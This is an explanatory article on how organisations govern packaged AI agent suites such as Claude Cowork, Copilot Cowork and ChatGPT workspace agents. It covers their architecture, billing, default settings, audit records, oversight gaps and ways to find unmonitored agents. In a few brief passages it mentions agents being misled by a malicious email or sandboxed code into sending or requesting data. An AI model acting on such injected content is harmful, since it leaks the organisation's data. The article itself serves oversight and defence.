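# Governing packaged AI agent suites: default settings, spending budgets and audit trails

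## What packaged agent suites are and how they are built

A packaged agent suite is a software product for organisations that includes a ready-made, general-purpose AI agent, its tools, billing and settings pages for controlling it. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in many steps. It can open files, search a mailbox, run code, fill in a spreadsheet and email the result, and it continues until the task ends or a person has to step in. The customer buys the agent, often as an addition to office software or a chat assistant it already pays for, and then has to decide who may use it, on which data and at what cost.

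Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells such an agent, called Claude Cowork. It became generally available, meaning open to every paying customer, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the vast majority of Cowork's use comes from outside engineering teams. People in operations, marketing, finance and legal departments mostly use it for tasks that support their main work, such as project updates and slide decks.

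Microsoft's Copilot Cowork followed on 16 June 2026. It is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI layer over applications such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where companies already keep their mail, meetings and documents. At release it ran on Anthropic's models, so the seller of a suite and the maker of its model can be different companies. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 used it. *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) put the share at nearly 80% by 17 November. Both figures count companies, not employees, so they are weak evidence of how heavily anyone uses it.

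To create one of OpenAI's workspace agents, an employee describes a workflow that the team repeats, and ChatGPT helps turn the description into an agent. Colleagues can then use the same agent in ChatGPT or Slack. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives examples from within OpenAI, including an accounting agent that prepares parts of the month-end close. OpenAI released the feature as a preview on 22 April 2026 and has since made it generally available to business and education customers.

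Google's nearest equivalent is Gemini Enterprise, introduced in October 2025, which gives employees ready-made agents and lets them build their own using company data. Amazon launched its counterpart, Quick Suite, the same month. It is a set of agents for research, data analysis and workflow automation that connects to business applications.

### One task, step by step

Suppose an account manager types "prepare Thursday's client review and send it".

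The request enters through a surface, which is any place where people can use the same agent, such as a desktop app, a web page, a phone or a chat channel. When an employee types the request, the typing is about the only step that always happens on their side. Some tasks start without a typed request. By June 2026, a workspace agent could also start on a schedule, in reply to a Slack message or on a signal from another program, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

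The request then goes to the agent runtime, the software that runs the agent. The runtime sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model can only produce output, so it uses a tool by writing a request, such as a calendar search for Thursday. The runtime carries out the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This loop may repeat dozens of times before the model returns a finished answer. For bigger jobs, Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* describes a plan at the start, subtasks where the work is complex, and several strands running in parallel. The model runs in a data centre whichever product the company buys, but the runtime can run either there or on the employee's computer.

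To write the review, the agent needs the calendar entry, the recent emails with the client and the account record in the customer database. It reaches them through connectors, links that let an agent read from or act in another application. The login a connector uses determines what it can get from that application. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* (October 2026), in a Cowork cloud session Anthropic's servers make the connector calls, and the login credentials never enter the sandbox, the isolated temporary computer on which the agent's code runs. Malicious code in the sandbox therefore could not steal the customer-database credentials from it, but might still influence what the agent requests through the connector.

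Whose login an agent uses matters as much as where the vendor stores it. The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent can have each user sign in personally, which limits the agent to what that user can already access. The builder can instead set up a shared connection, which uses a login belonging to the agent or its builder for everyone's requests. Agents in Slack generally depend on shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run to let each person sign in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April.

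Up to this point the agent has only read and drafted. Sending the review is a write action because it changes something outside the conversation. The model makes a tool request as before, and its output looks much the same whether or not a person will have to approve the request. The runtime, or the service that handles connector calls, checks the request against the permission settings and either executes it or pauses for approval. For a cloud agent, this check happens on the vendor's servers, and the account manager sees only the approval prompt.

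The computing cost of an agent's task depends heavily on how many tokens the model processes. Tokens are fragments of text that average somewhat less than an English word. Agents use many of them because the runtime resends the conversation to the model at each step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model processes *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. After thirty steps of 2,000 tokens, the conversation is only 60,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 930,000. Vendors can reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation for the repeated part, but a task with twice as many steps can still cost far more than twice as much.

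Vendors usually bill customers for agent work in credits rather than tokens. Microsoft calculates the credits for a Cowork task from four inputs: model use, the retrieval of context from company data, tool calls and running time. OpenAI lists similar factors, plus a few that depend more on the setting than the task, such as how many people use an agent and how active its Slack channel is. The client review therefore has no fixed price, and the same prompt could cost more a month later if the email history is longer.

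The last part is the log. As the agent works, the suite sends out telemetry, a stream of technical events for monitoring. In April 2026, Anthropic said these events included each tool and connector call, each file the agent read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved an action. Large companies collect such streams from all their systems in a central security log, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management), so analysts can search them together. An audit trail has to meet a stricter standard than telemetry, because it is a lasting record that lets a third person reconstruct who asked for what, what the agent did and who approved it. Telemetry may or may not be complete enough to serve as an audit trail. Activity in early versions of Cowork did not reach Anthropic's compliance records at all.

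### The employee's computer and the vendor's cloud

Cowork has run both on employees' devices and in the cloud. In a local session, the agent loop, including file access and web requests, runs directly on the employee's device, while code that Claude writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. In a cloud session, all of this runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure. Copilot Cowork and workspace agents run in their vendors' clouds.

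A local agent runs on a device that the company manages, so the company can restrict it with the software it already uses to configure laptops. A cloud sandbox runs outside the company's systems. By Anthropic's account, it cannot reach a customer's private network by default, and all its traffic has to pass through a checkpoint that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. As of October 2026, the default for Enterprise customers is no network access, which is more restrictive than the setup on most laptops.

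This makes the agent's work harder for the company to monitor. Many firms install endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for suspicious behaviour, but Anthropic tells customers that such software cannot monitor activity inside the local virtual machine or a cloud session. For a cloud task, the company has only the information that the vendor records and exports. Shutting the laptop also doesn't stop a cloud task.

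The separation is incomplete because a cloud session can still access the user's computer. If the account manager keeps last year's review in a folder on the laptop, the cloud runtime requests it through the Claude desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected and only while the app is online. The file's contents then go to Anthropic's servers for processing. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* (November 2026), Claude also needs the app to use the local browser or control the computer directly.

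Cowork customers are also losing the choice of where their tasks run. The newest version of Claude, which merges chat and Cowork, runs tasks only in the cloud.

### Who controls which settings

Four parties influence the settings. The vendor makes the suite and decides which settings exist and what their defaults are, meaning the values they have if nobody changes them. The administrator controls the suite for the whole organisation. A builder is an employee who configures an agent for others, and the user is whoever gives that agent work.

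Administrators usually use role-based access, in which they put people into groups and give each group a role with a list of permissions. As of April 2026, OpenAI has separate permissions for using agents, building them, publishing them to colleagues, publishing them with shared connections, and using them in Slack. Anthropic also lets the owners of an Enterprise account delegate parts of the administrator's job, such as billing. A role in the suite does not by itself give access to the customer database, because the database applies its own permissions to whichever login the connector uses.

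| | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork | Workspace agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Runs the cloud sandboxes; sets the dates on which new versions switch on (Nov 2026) | Chooses which models to offer; ships Cowork switched off (June 2026) | Ships agents switched off for Enterprise; sets write actions to ask first (June 2026) |
| Administrator | Access by group, team budgets, read or write access per connector (April 2026); network access, and whether members may skip approval prompts (Oct 2026) | Who has access, spending limits (June 2026); which plugins and skills are available (Nov 2026) | Roles, available apps and actions, credit limits by role (April 2026) |
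| Builder | Writes skills, reusable instructions that colleagues can run (April 2026) | Turns the result of a task into an app and shares it (Nov 2026) | Tools, type of login, approval rule for each write action, schedule, channels (June 2026) |
| User | Folders, tools and approvals within those limits (July 2026) | Requests for more credits (June 2026); reasoning effort (Nov 2026) | Own sign-in, where the agent uses personal accounts (June 2026) |

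The user's entry for Claude Cowork comes from Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* product page. The products differ most in the powers they give builders. In OpenAI's product, a builder can change the approval rule for write actions in some apps from "Always ask" to "Never ask", and that decision applies to colleagues who had no part in it. Someone who builds a skill in Cowork has no closely comparable power.

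The vendor has more control over this arrangement than the administrator does. Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, a November 2026 guide for its smaller business plan, Team, states that the merged product will turn on from 1 December 2026 unless an owner has chosen to keep it off. The separate version will end on 1 February 2027 for everyone except organisations under a special no-retention agreement, according to the guide. The merged product does not need the older Cowork switch to be on. Microsoft has gone further in one respect. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*, reported for the trade publication CRN that Microsoft now caps Copilot Chat use for employees without a paid licence, and that administrators can neither view nor adjust the caps.

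### From a price per seat to metered work

Companies first bought AI assistants at a flat monthly price for each employee, or seat. That pricing works tolerably well for a chat assistant, because each question produces one answer and the cost of an answer stays within bounds. It works poorly for an agent, which may take three steps or three hundred. OpenAI let customers use workspace agents free for two weeks and began charging credits on 6 May 2026. Microsoft kept the seat price and added a usage charge, so a company pays for each Copilot Cowork user's monthly licence and for each task.

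Millward (2026) reported in September, in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, that the Copilot Business subscription covers everyday AI work, while long agent tasks can draw on separately billed credits. Microsoft planned to make this arrangement the default for small and midsize businesses from 2 November. Millward (2026) later reported, in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*, that Microsoft had postponed the change to between January and March 2027 for new subscriptions bought through its resellers.

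Chat and agent products were merging while their prices separated. In June, employees used a visible switch to move from Copilot's chat to Cowork. On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft made Home, a single starting page with one text box for both, generally available. Microsoft's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) explains that a routing function called Auto now selects the model and the amount of reasoning for each task. Auto may also recommend moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, but the employee has to agree first. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), dated 23 October, describes a conversation that begins as chat and continues in the cloud when a task needs to run code or work with files, without asking the employee to approve the move.

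Auto also leaves a company knowing less in advance about how its tasks will run. Inside Cowork, a Microsoft decision model now sets the reasoning effort at every step, and Auto can split a complex job among several models working in parallel. Employees can still choose a model or an effort level themselves, but if they leave Auto on, it makes both choices, and both affect the bill. Microsoft (2026) confirmed at the end of November that the splitting had reached only customers in Frontier, its early-access programme. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's announcements, of which only 76 were generally available the day after.

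Autopilot, the most ambitious of them, began to reach Frontier customers on 17 November. *Microsoft Rebuilds Copilot Around Home, Code, Autopilot* (Millward, 2026) describes it as a persistent agent with its own identity, memory and workspace in the cloud, also on usage-based billing. An employee gives it a name, a role and a goal, and it can then watch channels, follow up on threads and do recurring work without further prompting. OpenAI has a similar product, called dots, which is on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise from 2 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An agent of this kind may prepare and send Thursday's client review because of a goal somebody set weeks earlier, without anyone asking for that review.

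## The oversight gaps that bundling creates and how to find them

Companies usually review software once, when they buy it. Someone checks what data the product handles, the lawyers read the contract, IT installs it, and from then on the product counts as approved. But a packaged agent suite changes every few weeks, runs in several places, works under its users' names and lets employees make new agents, so the suite in use soon differs from the one the company approved.

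Most of the gaps below come from that mismatch. Agents that employees install on their own are a separate problem, but a company with an approved suite may wrongly assume that nobody wants other agents.

### New capabilities in approved software

Anthropic first released Claude Cowork inside an app that customers already had, the Claude desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it appeared there on 12 January 2026 as a preview for subscribers to Max, a plan for individuals. By late March it was also available to business customers, and it was on by default. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) described a single switch that turned Cowork on or off for a whole organisation. A company that had approved the desktop app for chat now had an agent in it that could change files on employees' laptops, unless an owner of the account had turned it off.

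The gap keeps reopening because vendors release capabilities while companies approve products. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring for AI tools, reported two further cases: from 10 September, Claude's Chrome extension and a browser built into the desktop app were both on by default for Enterprise customers who had not already turned them off. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, confirms this for the built-in browser. Harmonic Security also warns that a role with "All capabilities" silently gains each new capability on the day Anthropic releases it.

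Some additions do require an administrator's decision. On 7 July Anthropic added write tools to its Microsoft 365 connector that let Claude send email and change calendars. Before anyone could use them, an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity system, had to consent to the new permissions, and a Claude administrator had to enable the tools. These steps were probably required because the tools needed new access to another company's system. A browser or a folder on a laptop needs only access that the employee already has, so nobody outside the suite has to agree.

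A reviewer can find these additions by reading the vendor's release notes since the last approval and marking every entry that lets the agent reach or change something new. The reviewer should also sign in with an ordinary employee's test account to see which features appear, because documentation lags behind the product. On 10 September, Harmonic Security found Dispatch, a feature for assigning Cowork tasks from a phone, in the desktop app on a Team plan, while Anthropic's documentation still listed it as available only on individual plans.

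### Cowork's missing records

A vendor can also release a new capability before its usual records cover it. According to Anthropic's March help page, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. The audit logs record events such as logins and changes to settings, and the Compliance API lets a company's own software fetch conversations and events from Anthropic. Cowork kept its conversation history on each employee's computer, outside Anthropic's retention rules, and administrators could not export it centrally. Anthropic's advice to companies that needed audit trails was "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

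Cowork became generally available on 9 April with this gap still open. On 21 May, Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 integrations built on the Compliance API. It listed the content they could fetch as chats, uploaded files and projects, and did not mention Cowork in that list.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), transcripts of Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone became available to compliance teams on 3 August, and transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers followed on 11 August. Both were released as a beta for Enterprise customers, which ended on 26 August. The desktop product had therefore been generally available for 124 days before a compliance team could fetch a transcript from it. Anthropic wrote in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that the extension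 "closes a gap".

In the meantime, an administrator's safest choice was to leave Cowork off. Until April that meant off for everyone, unless the company arranged selective access with Anthropic. The group access and connector limits introduced on 9 April let Enterprise administrators give Cowork to marketing but not to a team with regulated data, and block write actions across the organisation. Connectors were still either on or off for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* told companies that wanted different connectors for different teams to set up several organisations or enforce the difference through their own rules. Anthropic added per-role connector permissions on 28 May.

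As a substitute record of activity, companies could use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending telemetry between systems, to stream Cowork events into their central security logs. Spencer Niemi describes how the security team at Elastic, which makes log-search software, uses this method to monitor colleagues' use of Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But the export starts only when an administrator sets a destination for it, and Anthropic told customers in March, and still tells them, that it does not replace audit logging for compliance.

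A company usually cannot recover session records from the months before capture began. Sessions on employees' computers are captured only if the company has enabled the Compliance API, and Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that sessions that ended before capture began will not be listed. A company that turned on Cowork in April and now wants to know what Cowork did in May would have to rely on telemetry, if it set that up, the logs of connected applications, or whatever history is still on the laptops. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson in its course for administrators, advises turning on records before anyone gets access and adds that a record is not a control unless someone reviews it.

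Part of the gap also remained after August. Harmonic Security reported in September that the audit-log export still contained no Cowork events. The Compliance API is for Enterprise customers, so companies on the cheaper Team plan still rely on telemetry as their main central record.

A company can measure its own gap in a few minutes. The administrator's dashboard has shown Cowork use since April, so the company can compare the first day of use there with the date of the earliest Cowork transcript that the Compliance API returns. If the company has not deleted older transcripts, the gap is the days between those dates, for which it has no transcripts.

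### One agent on several surfaces

The desktop version of Cowork dates from January and the web and phone versions from July, yet the newer versions had transcripts eight days before the desktop version did. Vendors tend to build surfaces separately, and each surface gets its settings and records on its own schedule. The Compliance API began to return sessions from Claude's add-ins for Microsoft Office on 26 August, from its Chrome extension on 18 September and from the merged chat and Cowork product on 8 October, each time in beta. On 1 September, a compliance team could fetch a transcript of what an employee had done with Claude in Word, but not of a chat in the Chrome extension.

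Controls vary in the same way. The Office add-ins have their own administration pages, and Harmonic Security points out that Cowork's settings do not apply to them. Within Cowork, Anthropic says that an administrator's limits on network access do not cover web search, the web fetch tool, or connectors. Claude can therefore read other sites even when an administrator has limited the network to a few approved ones, which the administrator may not realize. Companies can now run their own endpoint detection sensor inside Cowork's local virtual machine, which used to be closed to such software, but this feature is in beta and does not extend to cloud sessions.

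A record meant to cover every surface can still fail on one of them. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* requires a newer version of the desktop app for monitoring cloud sessions than for monitoring local ones. Harmonic Security warns that on computers with an older version, cloud sessions produce neither telemetry nor an error message. The security team would see normal events from local work and have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

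A company can find such gaps by running one harmless task on every surface. A tester puts an invented phrase, such as "heron ledger 4417", in the request and sends it from the desktop app, the web page, a phone, Word, Slack and the browser extension. New transcripts take some minutes to appear, so the tester waits an hour before searching each record for the phrase. Telemetry omits prompt text by default, so the tester searches it by user and time instead. If a surface has left no trace in any record, the company can turn that surface off, fix the record-keeping, or have a named person accept the gap in writing.

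### Agents acting under an employee's name

When the account manager's agent sends the client review, the mail system records a message from the account manager. The entry looks the same whether the account manager wrote the message, approved the agent's draft after reading it, or never saw it because a scheduled task sent it. This happens because the agent uses the account manager's own login, an arrangement called delegated access. Delegated access keeps the agent within the employee's permissions, but the application's log no longer shows whether a person or a program acted.

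Web browsing has the same problem. Anthropic notes that when Cowork uses a browser, the traffic looks to the website as if it comes from the employee's computer, which it does, even if the employee is directing the session from a phone elsewhere. A firm investigating a suspicious purchase order on a supplier's website could easily question the wrong person.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft does this in Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents, by giving each agent an ID in Entra. The log then names the agent, but it may no longer name the person who asked. The problem is worse with Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack. According to Harmonic Security, it acts in channels through its own service accounts, and its access depends on the channel, not the person. Someone without permission to open a document could perhaps learn its contents by asking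 in a channel where the agent has access to it. Neither arrangement is enough for an investigation, which needs a record of both the person and the agent.

Controls for agents with their own identities were also less mature when Agent 365 launched. Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules for blocking risky sign-ins, was generally available for agents with delegated access but only in preview for those with their own identities, according to *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026).

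A third version of the problem arises when an agent's users share its builder's login, so everybody's requests appear under the builder's name. Microsoft calls these shared logins maker credentials. Pozin and Baroudi describe a search in Defender, Microsoft's security software, that lists the agents whose tools rely on them. The search was in preview in May 2026. Any company that has it should run it early, because each agent listed may let its users do things that only the builder has permission to do.

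For everything else, a small blind test works well. An employee changes a dummy customer record once by hand and once through the agent, and a colleague who doesn't know which change was which tries to tell them apart using the database's log. If the colleague can't, the company will have to match that log against the agent's own records. Cowork makes this possible because its telemetry puts one identifier on every event that follows from a single prompt and shares an account identifier with the Compliance API. But someone has to build and test the matching process before there is an incident to investigate.

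### Agents without an owner

An employee in operations builds an agent that compiles and publishes a status report for the department every Friday. A year later the employee has moved to another job, but the agent still runs, perhaps with the employee's login, and the people who receive the report assume that somebody looks after it. Publishing an agent takes minutes and requires no budget, so companies often have no step that requires anyone to name a successor.

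It is unclear how common ownerless agents are, but Microsoft evidently considers them common enough to need automation. The Agent 365 dashboard recommends that administrators assign owners to unclaimed agents, and one of the product's first automatic rules reassigns agents that have lost their owner. In May the rule worked only for agents made with Agent Builder, one of Microsoft's several tools for making them. Automatic reassignment may also give an agent an owner who has never heard of it. The Entra workflows that Pozin and Baroudi describe are probably more useful. They keep a sponsor assigned to each agent identity, and the sponsor is responsible for reviewing its access.

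Shared skills in Cowork can lose their owners in the same way. In April Anthropic told administrators that Cowork had no workflow for submitting, reviewing and approving skills, and that companies wanting one should build their own with a request form, a committee and a directory. Harmonic Security reported that, as of September, any user with the relevant permission could still publish a skill to the whole organisation without review. A skill has no login of its own, so a stale one is less dangerous than a forgotten agent with a shared connection, but it can still send people's work to an old template or a closed account for a long time.

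Administrators can find agents and skills whose owners have left by exporting the list of published ones, with owner and date of last use, and comparing it with the personnel department's list of current staff. Each one they find needs a new owner or should be deleted. They should also ask the remaining owners what each agent does and what would stop working if it were switched off. Someone who cannot answer is not really acting as the agent's owner. Anthropic recommends reviewing skills every quarter, which seems a sensible interval for agents as well.

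### Agents outside the suite

The suite's settings apply only to agents within the suite. An employee who finds the approved agent too slow or too restricted can install another one, and many such agents run on an ordinary laptop with the employee's own permissions. Microsoft names OpenClaw and Claude Code as typical examples. A local agent can read files and execute code without touching any company-managed cloud service, so it won't appear in the suite's records.

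Personal accounts are harder to notice, because the software is the same. On a company laptop, an employee can sign out of the firm's Claude account and into a private one, where Cowork is always on and the administrator has no settings at all. Enterprise customers can prevent this with tenant restrictions. The company's network equipment adds a line to all traffic bound for Claude, listing the permitted organisations, and Anthropic blocks access to any others. Harmonic Security, which sells products in this area and has reason to exaggerate, is right that without these restrictions "your admin toggles are a suggestion, not a control". It also notes that Team customers cannot use them, and that Anthropic's documentation does not list phone apps or the Chrome extension as covered.

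Agent 365 has a page called Shadow AI for finding local agents, which draws on Defender and on Intune, Microsoft's device management software. When the page appeared in May 2026, it showed administrators in Microsoft's early-access programme which Windows computers were running OpenClaw and let them apply Intune policies that block the common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. It also announced a preview for June that would show which tool servers each local agent was set up to use, which identities were associated with it and which cloud resources those identities could reach. The information about cloud resources is the most valuable, because the same agent is far more dangerous on a database administrator's laptop than on a test machine with no logins.

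An empty Shadow AI page therefore proves little. At launch, it meant only that Defender had found no OpenClaw on the Windows computers it monitors. The page would not have shown a Mac, a private laptop or a less well-known agent. Companies can supplement it with evidence that is easier to collect, such as network traffic to AI providers, lists of installed software and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Asking people directly, with a promise that nobody will get into trouble, also helps because they usually mention what the approved suite failed to do for them.

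### How bundling can improve oversight

Despite these gaps, a company probably wouldn't do better by buying its agents one at a time and examining each properly. A separately bought agent comes with its own accounts, logs and data retention rules, and the customer has to connect each of these to its existing systems or do without. In a suite, much of that connection already exists.

Microsoft's version of this argument is the most developed. Pozin and Baroudi describe how a company's sign-in rules for employees extend to agents working on their behalf. Purview, Microsoft's data governance product, can set retention periods for conversations with agents, place those conversations under legal hold for a lawsuit, and stop an agent from emailing a confidential file to an outsider, as it would stop a person. A company that has spent years classifying its documents gets some benefit from that work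 as soon as it adds agents.

When Anthropic finally extended the Compliance API to Cowork in August, customers who already used it for chats could fetch Cowork sessions with their existing access key, without building a new integration. The number of integrations has grown from 28 in May to more than a hundred, so many companies can read Claude's records in a security product they already own.

Cowork belonged to a suite with a working Compliance API and retention settings, but for months neither applied to it. A customer who assumed that the existing controls covered Cowork would have been wrong. Smaller gaps may remain. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says the Microsoft Purview integration draws on Claude's activity feed and chat conversations, but does not mention Cowork sessions in that description, so a company that relies on Purview should check whether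 it receives them. Bundling probably does make oversight easier, but each control starts to cover a new product on a particular date, and the customer has to check whether it applies yet. Microsoft and Anthropic are describing their own products here, and neither reports how often the inherited controls work in practice.

### Making an inventory

Every check so far depends on the company knowing which agents it has. Agent 365, which became generally available on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month, is largely meant to provide that inventory. Its registry lists each agent's publisher, platform, owner and permissions, the data and tools it can reach, and how much people use it. A map shows which agents are connected to each other.

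The registry lists agents made with Microsoft's own tools and those of partner companies that have prepared their products for it. Administrators can register others by hand. A synchronisation feature, in preview at launch, covers agents on other clouds. Once an administrator authorises a connection to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications, or to Google Cloud, the registry imports the agents it finds there and their descriptions. At first, administrators could do little more from the registry than delete an imported agent, and only where the other platform allowed it. Microsoft said it would later let administrators start and stop them.

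Microsoft has advertised the registry as "a complete view of all agents" in use. Pozin and Baroudi note in a footnote, however, that how much it shows about an agent depends on the agent's platform and on how it was built and registered, and that for some agents it has only a few of the fields. An entry that lists no connectors may belong to an agent that has none, or to one whose platform does not report them. Other agents have no entry at all. In May the synchronisation covered only Amazon and Google, so it would not have brought in a ChatGPT workspace agent or Cowork. It would also have missed anything in an employee's private account.

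Even with better synchronisation, a registry could list a general-purpose agent such as Claude Cowork on a single line while the legal department uses it to compare contracts and the sales team uses it to email customers. Those uses differ in almost everything an overseer cares about. So the inventory should have a row for each regular use, and separate rows where the same use runs on surfaces with different identities or records.

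Someone has to assemble such a list partly by hand. Companies that have a registry can start there, then add the published agents, plugins and skills shown on the suites' own administration pages. The connected applications are probably the most productive source after that. Mail systems, file stores and customer databases generally keep a list of the outside programs that users have authorised, and an agent that gets company data through a connector has to be on one of those lists, whether or not anyone registered it. Team leaders can fill in the rest, particularly scheduled tasks, which administrators can't switch on or off separately in Cowork.

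In the table below, the owner is a person who has agreed to answer for the agent, and the identity is the login that appears in the connected application's log. The record column needs the name of the log, its start date and the name of the person who reads it. If the answer is "none", the cell should contain that word, because an empty cell could also mean that nobody has looked. The filled row is an invented example based on the account manager's client review.

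| Agent and use | Surface | Owner | Identity used | Connectors | Budget | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork: weekly client reviews | Desktop app, local session | Head of account management | Each user's own login | Calendar (read); customer database (read); email (read and send) | $1,500 a month for the team | Compliance API since 1 September 2026; security analyst reads a sample every Monday |
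| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |

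## Choosing the default settings

An inventory lists a company's agents. Default settings, which apply even if no one has looked at them, largely determine what those agents can do.

Vendors tend to give smaller customers more open defaults. As of November 2026, Anthropic leaves Claude Cowork's cloud sessions on for Team customers and off for Enterprise customers. ChatGPT Business starts with its connectors, which OpenAI calls apps, switched on. ChatGPT Enterprise starts with a selected set, and new apps generally stay off until an administrator enables them, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* (December 2026). Vendors presumably expect a small firm to have nobody with time to switch features on, and a large one to have a security department that objects to features being switched on automatically. If so, the small firm also has nobody with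 time to switch off the features it doesn't want.

| Shipped default | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork | Workspace agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | On, except where the customer has enabled settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law (Nov 2026) | Off until an administrator enables billing (June 2026) | Off at launch for Enterprise (Nov 2026) |
| People covered | Everyone (Nov 2026) | Everyone, in the first spending policy (June 2026) | Roles that the administrator chooses (Nov 2026) |
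| Write actions | Ask in each task (Nov 2026) | Ask first when working in the browser (June 2026) | Always ask (Nov 2026) |
| Web | Browser on, including the import of sign-ins (Nov 2026) | Browser off (Aug 2026) | Builder can add web search (Nov 2026) |
| Later additions | Roles with "All capabilities" gain them (Sept 2026) | New services join spending policies (June 2026) | Apps on for Business; new ones generally off for Enterprise (Dec 2026) |

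### Turning the agent on, and for whom

Claude Cowork has one switch for the whole organisation and another for cloud sessions. An Enterprise owner has to turn on cloud sessions and then grant the capability to a group, so nobody gets them by accident. Team customers don't have group permissions, so they can have Cowork only for everyone or for no one. The practical way for them to run a small trial is to buy seats only for the people in it.

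As of June 2026, administrators gave people access to Copilot Cowork by enabling usage-based billing, according to Microsoft, so whoever controls billing also controls access to the agent. A separate setting determines whether employees without access can see that Cowork exists. Those who can see it can request access from inside the app, and the administrator gets a list of requests that shows why each person has no access.

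Starting with a small group limits the damage from a bad setting and lets one person review most of what the agents do. The argument for starting with everyone is that administrators are poor at guessing who will benefit. Most use of Claude Cowork comes from outside engineering, which few IT departments would have predicted. Starting with one or two people from every department probably gives most of both advantages.

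OpenAI lets an Enterprise administrator allow many people to use agents but only a few to build them. Event-triggered tasks, which start when something happens in a connected application, are off by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* (December 2026). In the same month, however, OpenAI turned on dots, its persistent agents, by default for the same customers, so a cautious default for one feature is a poor guide to a vendor's other defaults.

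### Models

In June 2026, Copilot Cowork offered several models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and an administrator could turn off any of them. As of December 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can set a starting model and reasoning level, or let each new chat open with the person's last choice. If two of a person's roles set different models, the higher-priority model applies, at the highest reasoning level allowed by any role that selects it. Adding someone to a second group can therefore unintentionally make that person's work more expensive. A workspace agent runs on the model its builder picked.

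Turning off expensive models often saves less than expected. A cheap model can cost more than an expensive one if it needs more steps or somebody has to redo its work, and a firm can't know which tasks will cost more on the cheap model until it has run them. The choice of model also doesn't limit which data an agent can reach. Unless a contract or regulator restricts which companies may process the firm's data, an administrator with an hour for the settings should spend very little of it choosing which models to allow.

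### Connectors, reading and writing

Each connector gives the agent access to more data and another place to make a mistake. Anthropic's admin guide advises companies to approve plugins (packages of skills and connectors) before launch. In 2026, Microsoft let administrators offer each Copilot Cowork plugin to everyone, chosen groups or nobody, according to its *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork*.

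Administrators easily overlook which accounts employees connect. In ChatGPT, an administrator can limit certain apps to accounts from listed email domains. As of December 2026, an empty list allows accounts from any domain, so an employee could connect a private mailbox to the company's ChatGPT.

Administrators can often let an agent read through a connector but not write. A connector is in effect a list of tools, such as one that searches messages and one that sends them, and the controls that Anthropic introduced in April let an administrator allow the first and disable the second. Once the sending tool is off, the agent can't send a message through that connector, even if a malicious email persuades it to try. An approval prompt gives weaker protection, because a tired employee might approve the request.

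Data can still leak through an agent with a read-only connector, because an agent that reads the customer database may have another way to send data out. Cowork relies on connectors to label their read-only tools, but Anthropic notes that most custom connectors don't (November 2026). By default, employees therefore have to approve those connectors' tools in every task, even the harmless ones.

For most apps, OpenAI lets administrators enable read and write actions separately. Administrators also choose whether to allow all actions that OpenAI or the app's maker adds later, only read actions, or none. Choosing none doesn't affect existing actions, so an administrator who wants a read-only app also has to turn off the write actions it already has.

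It is less clear how far these limits apply to workspace agents. OpenAI's security overview from April says the administrator's app settings determine which actions are available, while its December help page says each agent's builder chooses the actions. Before relying on the workspace setting, an administrator should build a test agent and have it try one harmless write action that the setting forbids.

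Builders can narrow an action further by describing a limit in ordinary language, for example that the agent may only send email to the company's own domain. ChatGPT turns the description into a rule for them to review. According to OpenAI (November 2026), these rules limit what the agent can request but do not filter what comes back. If a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", the agent can still find a confidential email while searching for something else.

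### The browser

A read-only connector offers much less protection if the agent can also use a browser. An agent that can't edit a customer record through the connector may be able to open the database's web page, where the employee is already signed in, and edit the record there.

Microsoft released browser use in Copilot Cowork with the default set to off. When an administrator enables it, Cowork opens a hidden tab in the Edge browser on the employee's computer and uses that person's existing sign-ins. Microsoft explained in June 2026 that Cowork can access whatever the employee can, and that the company's web filters and data rules still apply. Browser use works only while the employee's browser session is active, which rules out scheduled overnight tasks.

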